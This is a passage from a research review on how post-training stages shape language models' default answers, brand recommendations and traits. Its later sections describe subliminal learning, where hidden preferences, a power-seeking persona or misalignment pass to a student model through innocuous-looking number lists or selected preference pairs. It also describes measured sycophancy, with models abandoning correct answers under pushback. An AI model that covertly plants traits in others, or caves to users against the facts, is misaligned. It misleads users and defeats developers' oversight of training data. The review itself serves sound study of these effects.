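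People's answers vary much more. Parikh compared the models with American students who listed examples of the same categories for psychologists about twenty years ago. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. Pooling eight answers from each model with one from each person could distort the comparison, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories that allowed it. The top answer then got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The tasks don't match exactly, because the students were listing as many examples as they could. Still, models rarely give some answers that people often give first. Orange made up 14% of the students' first answers for fruit but only 3 of the models'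 828 answers.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' favourites either. Potato is more common than carrot in English text, but when models named a vegetable, 92% of their answers were carrot and only 4 of 828 were potato. Of the words the models gave in each category, their favourite was the most common in English text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the favourites come from pretraining, models must be learning something subtler than word counts, such as which tree writers tend to mention when any tree would do.

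### Base models already favour the usual answer

Parikh also ran the census on checkpoints from different training stages. The table shows their surprisal in bits, a measure of how unusual a model's answers are among those of the 105 assistants.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

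Most of the change happens at SFT in all three. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the drop of 3.44 bits means its answers became about eleven times as likely among other assistants. The share of its answers matching the most common answer rose from 23% to 54% at SFT and was 57% at the end of training. These results are for naming things, but Parikh found that when a model has to choose between brands, the main shift comes at DPO.

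The table probably overstates how much SFT changes a model's favourites, because some of the base models' continuations weren't answers at all. The ranking test described earlier avoids this problem by comparing about six popular answers. Parikh found that base models ranked the usual answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the model, compared with about 17% expected by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the usual answer's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%.

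So SFT mostly taught this model to give answers it already ranked first, and made it somewhat more likely to pick them. But the ranking covers only words that assistants favor, and in about a third of the categories even this model ranked another candidate first. The test also can't show whether Olmo's base model learned to say oak from ordinary web pages or from the assistant-written text in its midtraining.

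"Serendipity" is an exception to the general pattern. The 32-billion-parameter base model never produced it in 199 answers to "Pick a word". After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The base model's true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, but even then SFT would have made the word roughly nine times as common.

The SFT data is a plausible source of "serendipity", which appears in 395 of its 2.15 million examples. Some of these examples teach the model to use software tools, including an imaginary one that returns random words. That tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. An older assistant probably wrote the tool's replies, and Olmo may have picked up the word from that assistant. Nobody has retrained the model without those examples, so this remains a correlation. DPO then reduced the word's share of Olmo's answers to 7%, and RLVR reduced it to 2% in the finished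 model. Across assistants the share is 46%, so other companies' training must favour the word much more strongly.

### Teaching a model only the form of a metaphor

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT reveals and amplifies convergence but doesn't introduce it. They first gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to tuned checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. In the two Olmo models, the average similarity between answers was about 0.8 after SFT and rose by at most 0.04 afterwards.

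They read the Tülu 3 results the same way, but those results fit their argument less well. The two Tülu models scored 0.71 and 0.73 after SFT and about 0.81 at the end. Nearly all of the increase came at DPO. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. By that standard, Tülu 3's answers had hardly converged before DPO.

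Fortier and colleagues then ran a more informative test in which they controlled the SFT data. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instructions with answers, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test or used the images that models usually choose for those topics. A strong preference for one image would therefore be hard to attribute to the new metaphors.

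The trained model did prefer certain metaphors. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. Its preferences were similar but weaker when the 30 examples used a less common form, "Like Y, X is".

Next, in separate runs, they added a single metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth choice, the share was 1% to 12%. The last set used food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, and the model didn't pick up any of them.

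Most of these runs trained a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated the main comparisons while training all of the model's weights. The results below show the percentage of metaphors that used the named image.

| Topic | Favourite image | Form only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
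| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The food images appeared in 0% of the answers, but the food examples may still have had an effect. The favourite's share fell for every topic, and the 47-point drop for nostalgia is far more than sampling error in 100 answers would explain. One odd example per topic seems to have weakened the old default without creating a new one, although ruling out chance differences between training runs would require repeating the training.

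The model did develop a new habit of using the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it. This contradicts the claim that SFT can't introduce an answer.

A simple calculation shows why one copy might fail and several succeed. Suppose each copy multiplies the odds of its image by five, which is roughly the size of the increases in the table. After $k$ copies,

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = 5^k \times \text{odds}_{\text{before}}$$

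If each copy multiplies an answer's odds by five, a river that starts at 50% rises to 83% after one copy, while an image that starts at 2% rises to only 9%. If the sandwich starts with odds of 1 to 10,000, one copy raises it to 0.05%, which would probably not show up in 100 samples, but five copies raise it to 24% and seven to 89%. Real training won't follow this rule exactly. Still, SFT doesn't have to treat familiar and unfamiliar answers differently to produce the pattern, because the same change in odds can look like amplification or failure depending on the answer's starting probability.

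It is hard to say how this result scales to a commercial model. Seven copies were only about 0.7% of this small dataset, and a dataset of millions of examples could repeat one image thousands of times, especially if a single model wrote many of the answers. But the researchers used the model from its fourteenth pass through the data, so it had trained on even a single sandwich example fourteen times. Because Claude wrote the 30 examples, they may also have taught the model some of Claude's taste in metaphors as well as a form. The experiment covered only one base model and five topics.

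### Asking base models in an assistant's voice

If the preference for the river metaphor was already in the base model, a suitable prompt should bring it out without further training. Fortier and colleagues tested this on three base models. When the prompt was just "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the metaphors varied, and one continuation compared time to a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, as an assistant might, the answers became much more alike, and each model had clear favourites. The table shows these favourites and their shares, and its last column repeats the form-only model's favourites from the previous table.

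| Topic | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Qwen3 base | Llama 3.1 after form-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% | River |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% | Photograph |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% | Shadow |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% | Map |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% | Seed |

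This is good evidence that a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant. The result for Llama and the river also meets the first section's test for revealing, since the base model, with only a prompt, gives that answer at least as often as the fine-tuned model does.

It is weaker evidence that the assistants' particular favourites come from pretraining. Llama's favourite changed between the base model and the form-only model for three of the five topics. Olmo's and Qwen's base models preferred to call time a thief, but only 4.5% of the reanalysed metaphors from *Artificial Hivemind* mentioned a thief. Something after pretraining, or at least something missing from this prompt, seems to make the river metaphor so dominant.

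Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one it expresses. Their tests with example metaphors support this. After three familiar metaphors, 82% of the continuations about time used a river, compared with 27% after three less conventional ones. Most of the other continuations in the second group were spread over many images. Examples about nature led to more continuations with mist, seeds and fog. A base model therefore doesn't have one default for SFT to uncover, and an experimenter who tries enough prompts can find evidence for several defaults.

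Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a similar effect in the probabilities of the next token. They used the branching factor, roughly the number of tokens a model is effectively choosing between at each step:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a whole answer and $N$ is its length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Post-training usually divided the branching factor by two to five. At the start of a reply, which is all that a one-word answer contains, it could drop from 12 to 1.2.

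When the researchers began a base model's reply with a short assistant-like phrase, such as "Sure", the model's branching factor also dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training steers a model towards openings that already lead to predictable text. This supports part of Fortier and colleagues' argument. But a low branching factor shows only that a model has few likely continuations, and these could still differ between two models.

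### Random numbers settle on a pattern

Asking a model for random numbers lets researchers compare its whole distribution of answers across training stages, because there are few possible answers. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) gave fifteen tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a random digit, to checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from a formal "According to my calculations" to a pirate's greeting, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

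The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. For example, one opening led to a preference for 7 and another for 1. After SFT, all the openings gave nearly the same distribution of answers, which resembled one the base model had already produced with some opening. Samanta and colleagues call this base distribution the seed, by analogy with the small crystal around which a liquid solidifies.

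They summarise the collapse with a ratio. Let $d(s, q)$ be the distance between the seed $s$ and another distribution $q$, based on the squared differences in the probability of each number. Then

$$r = \frac{\max_{q \in \text{SFT}} d(s, q)}{\max_{q \in \text{base}} d(s, q)}$$

A low ratio means that even the most distant SFT distribution is much closer to the seed than the most distant base distribution is. The ratio fell sharply at SFT in both model families.

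This is strong evidence that SFT makes the wording of the prompt matter less, but weaker evidence that SFT selects a pattern the base model already had. The researchers chose the seed afterwards by taking the closest match to the SFT results from up to 100 base distributions, and among that many, one will often be fairly close. The ratio can also be low mainly because the base distributions are so spread out. Predicting the seed from the base model before running SFT would be a much better test, which Samanta and colleagues propose as future work.

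They also found that a distribution from OLMo 2's base model could serve as the seed for Tülu 3. They present this as one model family predicting another, but they found the distribution by searching for the one that best matched Tülu 3's SFT answers. The match still suggests that base models from different developers contain similar patterns, which could help explain why their assistants agree.

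The later training stages shifted probability towards the seed's most likely numbers. Samanta and colleagues took the numbers that covered 90% of the seed's probability and added up the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. By the end of training, this total was 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tülu 3. The shift didn't occur for random numbers from 1 to 500. The researchers conclude that DPO and RLVR redistribute probability among answers that SFT has already established.

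The method worked least well on the tasks closest to taste. For random colours and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings gave a base distribution that matched the SFT model's. Later training still concentrated the model's answers on those that SFT had made common. This doesn't always happen, though. DPO and RLVR made "serendipity" much rarer after SFT had made it Olmo's top word.

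### The same base model can lead to different defaults

These findings bear on an older argument about post-training. In its best-known form, quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training, so the later stages must do more than set a format.

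The hypothesis is easier to defend for default answers, because giving one takes almost no skill. Any base model can write "oak" or "serendipity". But the hypothesis also explains less about default answers, for the same reason. A base model can also write "maple", so its ability to write a word is little help in predicting whether the finished assistant will favour it.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much later training can matter. According to Parikh, V3-0324 and V3.2 trace back to the same base model, with no separate pretraining run between them. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in the census, so its answers were fairly close to those of other assistants. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third most unusual result of the 105, which means its answers were on average about a third as likely among other models as V3-0324's. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the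 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. V3.2 also gave answers such as Esperanto for a language and the Charleston for a dance more often.

Much of this difference comes from how widely the two models spread their answers. When Parikh requested temperature 0, which should make a model give its most likely answer, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. At the normal temperature, the models' most common answers differed in 40 categories, but eight samples from such a varied model don't identify its most likely answer very reliably. A gap remained at temperature 0, and differences in pretraining can't explain it. V3.2 went through both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and without a checkpoint between them, nobody outside the company can tell which one changed its answers.

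## When does a model start to prefer one thing to another?

A base model can name a tree much as a finished assistant does. Recommending a browser is a different task because it means putting one option above the others. The best stage-by-stage evidence on recommendations comes from Parikh's brand study, which finds that most of the change comes later, at DPO, even though the DPO preference data hardly mentions brands. Separate research, in which models pass on a favourite animal through lists of numbers, suggests some ways this could happen.

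### From naming a brand to picking one

Parikh asked 102 models about 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers. Three questions asked for a single brand, using the verbs "name", "choose" and "recommend". In a fourth test, the model could answer a request for a recommendation in any form and then had to say which brand it would pick.

| What the model had to do | How often it gave the brand it usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' top brand differs from the one they name |
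|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Give recommendations, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

Part of the fall from 89% to 31% comes from the design of the last test. Models typically list four brands before they pick one, so even a random choice from the list would often be a different brand from the usual one. When a model's usual brand was on its list, the model picked it 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw. But chance can't explain why the models agree on the replacement. For each of the last three questions, the most common brand still made up 60% to 69% of the answers on average. The switch also appeared in more than half of the categories at each of the 12 labs with at least three models in the test, so it isn't specific to one company.

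| Category | Named | Recommended | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox | Firefox |
| Airline | Delta | Singapore Airlines | Singapore Airlines |
| Search engine | Google | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Beer | Heineken | Guinness | Sierra Nevada |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Walmart | Aldi |
| Laptop | Dell | Lenovo | Apple |

Parikh describes the picked brands as mostly niche and specialist. That description fits Brooks and Sierra Nevada well, but not Apple laptops, Sony cameras or Hyundai's electric cars. "What a well-informed friend would suggest" might be a closer description, but it is too vague to test.

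A bias toward the developer's own products explains very little of what models recommend. Anthropic's models recommend Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other labs' models, but Google's models recommend Google's search engine and browser less often than other labs' models do. Recent product reviews don't seem to be the source either. Claude Opus 5.5 never used web search when it was available, and it still moved away from the named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models do.

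### The pick moves at DPO

To find the stage responsible, Parikh ran the "I'd pick" test on every checkpoint of three open models. The table shows the picked brand's share against the named brand, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ.

| Model | Base | SFT | Change at DPO, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
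| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

SFT changed the share by only 4 to 6 points, lowering it in both Olmo models. DPO raised it in all three models, and RLVR left it about the same. By the end of DPO, the share was about 18 points above the base model's for Olmo 3 7B, 15 for Tülu 3 and 10 for Olmo 3.1 32B. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning rose from 58% to 79% between its base and finished versions, but Nvidia released no checkpoints from the stages in between.

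DPO still raised the picked brand's share by 9 to 14 points when the models chose from lists that their own SFT checkpoints had written, so the result doesn't depend on Parikh's choice of brands. SFT looks more important when there is no list. When asked directly for a recommendation, Olmo 3.1 32B moved a long way towards the picked brand at SFT, and further at DPO.

The sauce question follows the same course. Pesto's rise in Olmo 3 7B, described in the first section, came mostly at DPO, and ketchup fell from 72% to 6% over the same stages. Parikh tested 23 everyday categories in which assistants give one answer when asked to choose something and another when asked to name something. Most of these tastes moved far less than the taste for pesto. Parikh measured how much the word "choose" raises the odds of the chosen answer compared with the word "name". On average, DPO multiplied that effect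 by about 1.5 in Olmo 3 7B, 1.1 in Tülu 3 and 1.2 in Olmo 3.1 32B.

### The preference data contains almost no brands

The preference data contains no large set of examples that directly teach the picks, such as Brooks and Firefox. Parikh searched it for requests that mention one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend", "best" or "which". In Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs, the picked brand came first in three chosen answers and one rejected answer. The named brand came first in five chosen answers and five rejected ones. This search would miss praise for Firefox in a conversation about something else.

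DPO does not appear to have strengthened whatever was already likely, which is what the theory that raters prefer familiar text predicts. That would have helped the base model's second choice, but DPO did not favour second choices over the picked brands, and the two were the same in only two or three of the 26 categories. If anything, DPO helped brands that were less likely in the base model. The correlation between how likely a brand was in the base model and how much DPO raised it was -0.16, -0.14 and -0.23 in the three models. These correlations account for only about 2% to 5% of the variation, so a general push away from likely brands explains little of the result.

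Parikh suspects that brand preferences come from the judge models that rate the preference data. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one. If Tülu 3 picked up GPT-4o's taste this way, DPO should move it towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. Parikh took the categories where GPT-4o's recommendation differs from the base model's favourite and gave each checkpoint a list with both brands. DPO moved the pick towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14.

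This result only weakly supports the theory. The GPT-4o that Parikh tested was a later release than the one that rated Tülu 3's data. More importantly, assistants mostly agree on what to recommend, so the brand GPT-4o recommends is often the one other assistants recommend too. If DPO moved Tülu 3 towards the brand that most assistants recommend for some other reason, this test would give the same result. A better test would use only the categories where GPT-4o disagrees with the other assistants, if there are enough of them.

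Judges also can't fully explain Olmo 3's preferences. In half of its preference pairs, no judge compared the answers, because Qwen3 32B's answer was always marked as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. Parikh tested whether DPO moved the Olmo models towards Qwen3 32B's favourite brands. The 7B model moved 4 points away from them and the 32B model moved 3 points towards them, but neither change differed reliably from zero.

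### A favourite animal can pass through lists of numbers

A taste that comes from a judge or from the model that wrote the answers has to pass through text about other things. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that something like this can happen. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model gets a system prompt that tells it to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers. A student model starts as a copy of the teacher without the prompt and goes through SFT on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

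Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that had started pretraining from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. Here is a simplified version. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's weights plus a small change $\delta$ that makes it love cats. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

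$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is, and a list of numbers will do. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$ and the guarantee disappears. The argument covers a teacher with altered weights, so it applies only by analogy to one that gets its love of cats from a system prompt.

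The effect also depends on the animal, the training settings, the model and the prompt. With Qwen2.5 7B, Cloud and colleagues could pass on a preference for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, but not for the other animals they tried. Nief and colleagues changed the training settings and also succeeded with eagles, owls and wolves, but not dolphins. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. In their tests, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 13% when there was no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

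Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, produced subliminal learning while training all of a model's weights, after adjusting the learning rate and using up to a million examples. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, which would make it nearly irrelevant to pipelines like Olmo 3's. In Feng's experiments, repeating the same 10,000 examples worked poorly compared with adding new ones. DPO also passed on the teacher's preference, with the teacher's numbers as the chosen answers and the untrained model's as the rejected ones. About 26,000 pairs had almost no effect, but 250,000 were enough. That is about the size of Olmo 3's preference data, although in Feng's data a teacher with a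 preference for cats wrote every chosen answer.

### A shared starting point helps but isn't necessary

If subliminal learning only worked between copies of one model, it couldn't explain how GPT-4o or Qwen might influence Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested for this limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small base models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They trained students under many settings on number lists from teacher models that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on ordinary number lists. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference for the animal than every control, and the typical gain among those students.

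| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These successes are far too frequent to be luck, so the teacher and student don't need a shared starting point, though having one makes a large difference. Between unrelated models, most runs failed, and the successful ones usually gained only a point or two. Many of the strongest results needed such long training that the students became worse at ordinary text. The gains were steadier when the student wrote ordinary text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With that method,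 a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities include those for words like "bear", and removing the animal names from the training loss greatly weakened the effect.

The number lists may work partly through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that used each number as often as the teacher did, but in random order. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models. They kept only 5% to 36% in a second family of models, so the signal there lay mostly in the order of the numbers.

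The most relevant result comes from pretraining checkpoints, where the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up developed at different times. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, a teacher with only 2,000 steps of pretraining could influence students with 8,000 or more. Teachers with long pretraining had stronger preferences but could teach almost nothing to a student with 2,000 steps. So pretraining may determine whether a model can absorb a preference, even when a later stage supplies it. These models had about 160 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the same schedule holds for models fifty times larger.

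### How many weak hints add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that doesn't need number lists or a shared start. They begin with an empirical regularity. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$, a model's log-probabilities roughly follow

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r) \rangle$$

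where $\phi$ turns the system prompt into a vector, $\psi$ turns the prompt and response into another, and the brackets multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. The vectors have roughly 10,000 entries, which is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. "You love owls" then corresponds to a direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, the difference that the system prompt makes compared with having none. Every training example points at least slightly along this direction or against it, even an example about tax law.

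For a preference pair with chosen response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, the pull towards owls is

$$\langle v,\; \psi(p, r^+) - \psi(p, r^-) \rangle$$

This quantity is approximately how much the owl prompt increases a model's log-probability for the chosen response, minus how much it increases the log-probability for the rejected one. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the vectors. The method, logit-linear selection, scores every pair in an ordinary preference dataset this way and keeps the highest-scoring pairs.

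A rough calculation shows why tiny pulls can matter. Suppose each pair pulls the model towards owls by 0.02 on average, with random variation of about 1 either way, though a person reading the pair would find nothing about owls in it. The total pull grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 pairs the pull is 2 and the noise is about 10, so the noise hides the pull. After 10,000 pairs the pull is 200 and the noise about 100, and after 250,000 the pull is 5,000 and the noise about 500.

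In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, Syla and Li (2026) explain why the effect might transfer between models. The theory assumes that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's default vector, $\phi(\varnothing)$, and that different models have similar $\psi$ vectors. If so, a pair that pulls one model towards owls should pull another the same way. The experiments support this, at least for selected data. Models trained on the chosen subsets took on favourite animals, a power-seeking persona or the habit of replying in another language, even though the language experiment used only English examples. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same subset works on models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated the approach with sycophancy and misalignment, and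 the selected pairs increased the target trait in every student compared with a random subset.

The account's main weakness as an explanation for brand tastes, as the random subset shows, is that the consistent pull comes from selection. In an unselected dataset, the pulls towards Firefox and away from it could cancel out. For a taste to form, something would have to tilt the whole dataset the same way. A single judge, or a single model writing all the chosen answers, could do that.

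### Sycophancy learned from neutral pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a tilt in Olmo 3's real preference data. They studied whether models give in when challenged. They asked factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed its correct answer to a wrong one 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. RLVR made little difference.

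The data doesn't appear to teach models to agree with users who are wrong. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 of those, and the model never abandons a right answer in any of them. Chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only 11% of the time.

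DPO's loss explains how the trait could get in anyway. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_C(a)\, p_R(b)}{p_C(b)\, p_R(a)}$$

Taking logs gives $\log \frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log \frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}$. DPO fits these odds with its own measure of how much more likely each answer has become since the reference model, so the loss is lowest when

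$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The student learns the difference between its two teachers. Even a habit that is rare in $C$ can become more common in the student if it is much rarer in $R$. In these tests, Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

The formula applies only to the prompts in the data, so it can't show whether the difference carries over to arguments about facts. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of the model with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. With Qwen3 32B as the chosen side and Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected side, the student gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels on the same answers reduced this to 0.6%. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than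 half of DPO's increase, while six other methods that learn from contrasts between answers matched or exceeded it.

This is the strongest causal evidence so far that neutral-looking preference data can change a trait, but the exact cause is less certain. Larger models gave in more often, so a pair of teachers with a big gap in sycophancy usually also has a big gap in size. The student may be learning to behave like a large model in general, which includes being more sycophantic. That would still be an unintended trait from neutral data, but a developer couldn't fix it by matching the teachers on sycophancy alone.

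Attempts to find which examples were responsible failed. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible, according to the model's internal activations, had little effect. Logit-linear selection didn't help much either. Training on the 25,000 pairs it scored highest for sycophancy made students less than 3 points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. The same selection worked well on an older preference dataset without the large-against-small design, probably because nearly all of Olmo 3's Qwen pairs carry a little of the signal, so no subset carries much more than another. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

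DPO doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic. Tülu 3's official checkpoints became slightly less sycophantic at the DPO stage, but sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. The official DPO stage still moved Tülu 3's brand picks by 11 points, so that shift had a different cause from the one that makes models sycophantic.

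This result also makes Parikh's failed test on the Olmo models less damaging. Parikh tested whether they moved towards Qwen3 32B's favourite brands. If DPO teaches the difference between two models, they should instead move towards the brands that Qwen3 32B recommends much more often than Qwen3 0.6B does, which may not be its favourites. Suppose the large model recommends Chrome 60% of the time and Firefox 30%, and the small one recommends Chrome 80% and Firefox 5%. Chrome is the large model's favourite, but the difference between the models favours Firefox.

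### Can a judge's scores carry a taste?

In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from many models, so when it had not written the chosen answer, its taste would have to pass through the ratings. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can happen, using a student that wrote lists of numbers and a judge instructed to love one animal. Both were Qwen2.5 7B. The student wrote five lists for each prompt. The chosen list was the one whose probability under the judge rose most when the animal-loving prompt replaced a neutral one, and the rejected list was the one whose probability rose least.

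After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. SFT on the chosen lists alone raised it by only 0.9 points. Results were also clear for lions but weak for pandas. So the labels can pass on a preference, and the contrast between answers again matters more than the chosen answers themselves. But this judge is artificial, because subtracting the neutral score removes everything except its preference for cats. A real judge's ratings depend mostly on accuracy, clarity and length.

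In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) instead used the judge's whole score as the reward in GRPO. The student models wrote invented words or numbers, and the researchers compared pairs of runs whose judges preferred different animals. The students moved towards their own judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text type and animals. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

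The effects were very small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful cases the students' sampled answers did not detectably change. When the judge came from a different model family, Kim and Choi detected no effect. GPT-4o and the Llama model under Tülu 3 are from different families, so this counts against the judge explanation for brands, but it doesn't rule it out. A judge's tastes can have little effect when it compares strings of nonsense, and far more when it compares two pages of advice. These experiments also used the probability that the judge gave to the text as the score, while GPT-4o gave ratings.

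Much of the effect on the student seems to come from having the animal's name in the judge's prompt at all, rather than from the judge's liking for the animal. When the judge was told to love an animal, the student moved towards it in five of six tests. Telling the judge to hate the animal left most of its scoring pattern unchanged, and the student still moved towards the animal in three of six tests. A model that has a taste without such a prompt may score text quite differently.

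### One lab, and one model that doesn't fit

All of the stage-by-stage evidence on brands comes from the Allen Institute's pipelines, which share much of their training recipe. Models from every major lab make the same switch from Nike to Brooks, but the switch could happen at a different stage if a company relies less on DPO and more on reinforcement learning against a judge.

The sampled answers do not always match the log-probabilities. They do for Olmo 3.1 32B, which chose the picked brand in 46% of samples after SFT and 61% after DPO, with no change at RLVR. Tülu 3 went from 38% to 49% at DPO and then to 55% at RLVR, although its log-probabilities did not change at that last stage. For Olmo 3 7B, the exception mentioned earlier, the sampled rate barely changed until RLVR, when it rose by 6 points.

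Those 6-point rises may be partly noise. Parikh took five samples for each of roughly 90 to 150 lists, which gives a standard error of around 3 points for a difference between two checkpoints. The 15-point gap between the two measures in Olmo 3 7B after DPO is too large to be noise. Feng saw a similar mismatch, in which the model's probability of saying "cat" climbed for a thousand training steps before the word appeared in its samples, probably because the sampling software discards unlikely words. That can hide a rare answer, but it shouldn't hide one with a probability near a half. A more likely cause of Olmo's gap is that the log-probability test forces the reply to begin "I'd pick", while a sampled reply can begin with any words.

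Olmo 3 7B also had the largest shift in log-probability of the models at DPO, but the brands it picked in chat hardly changed.

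## Which stage sets a model's opinions and stated wants?

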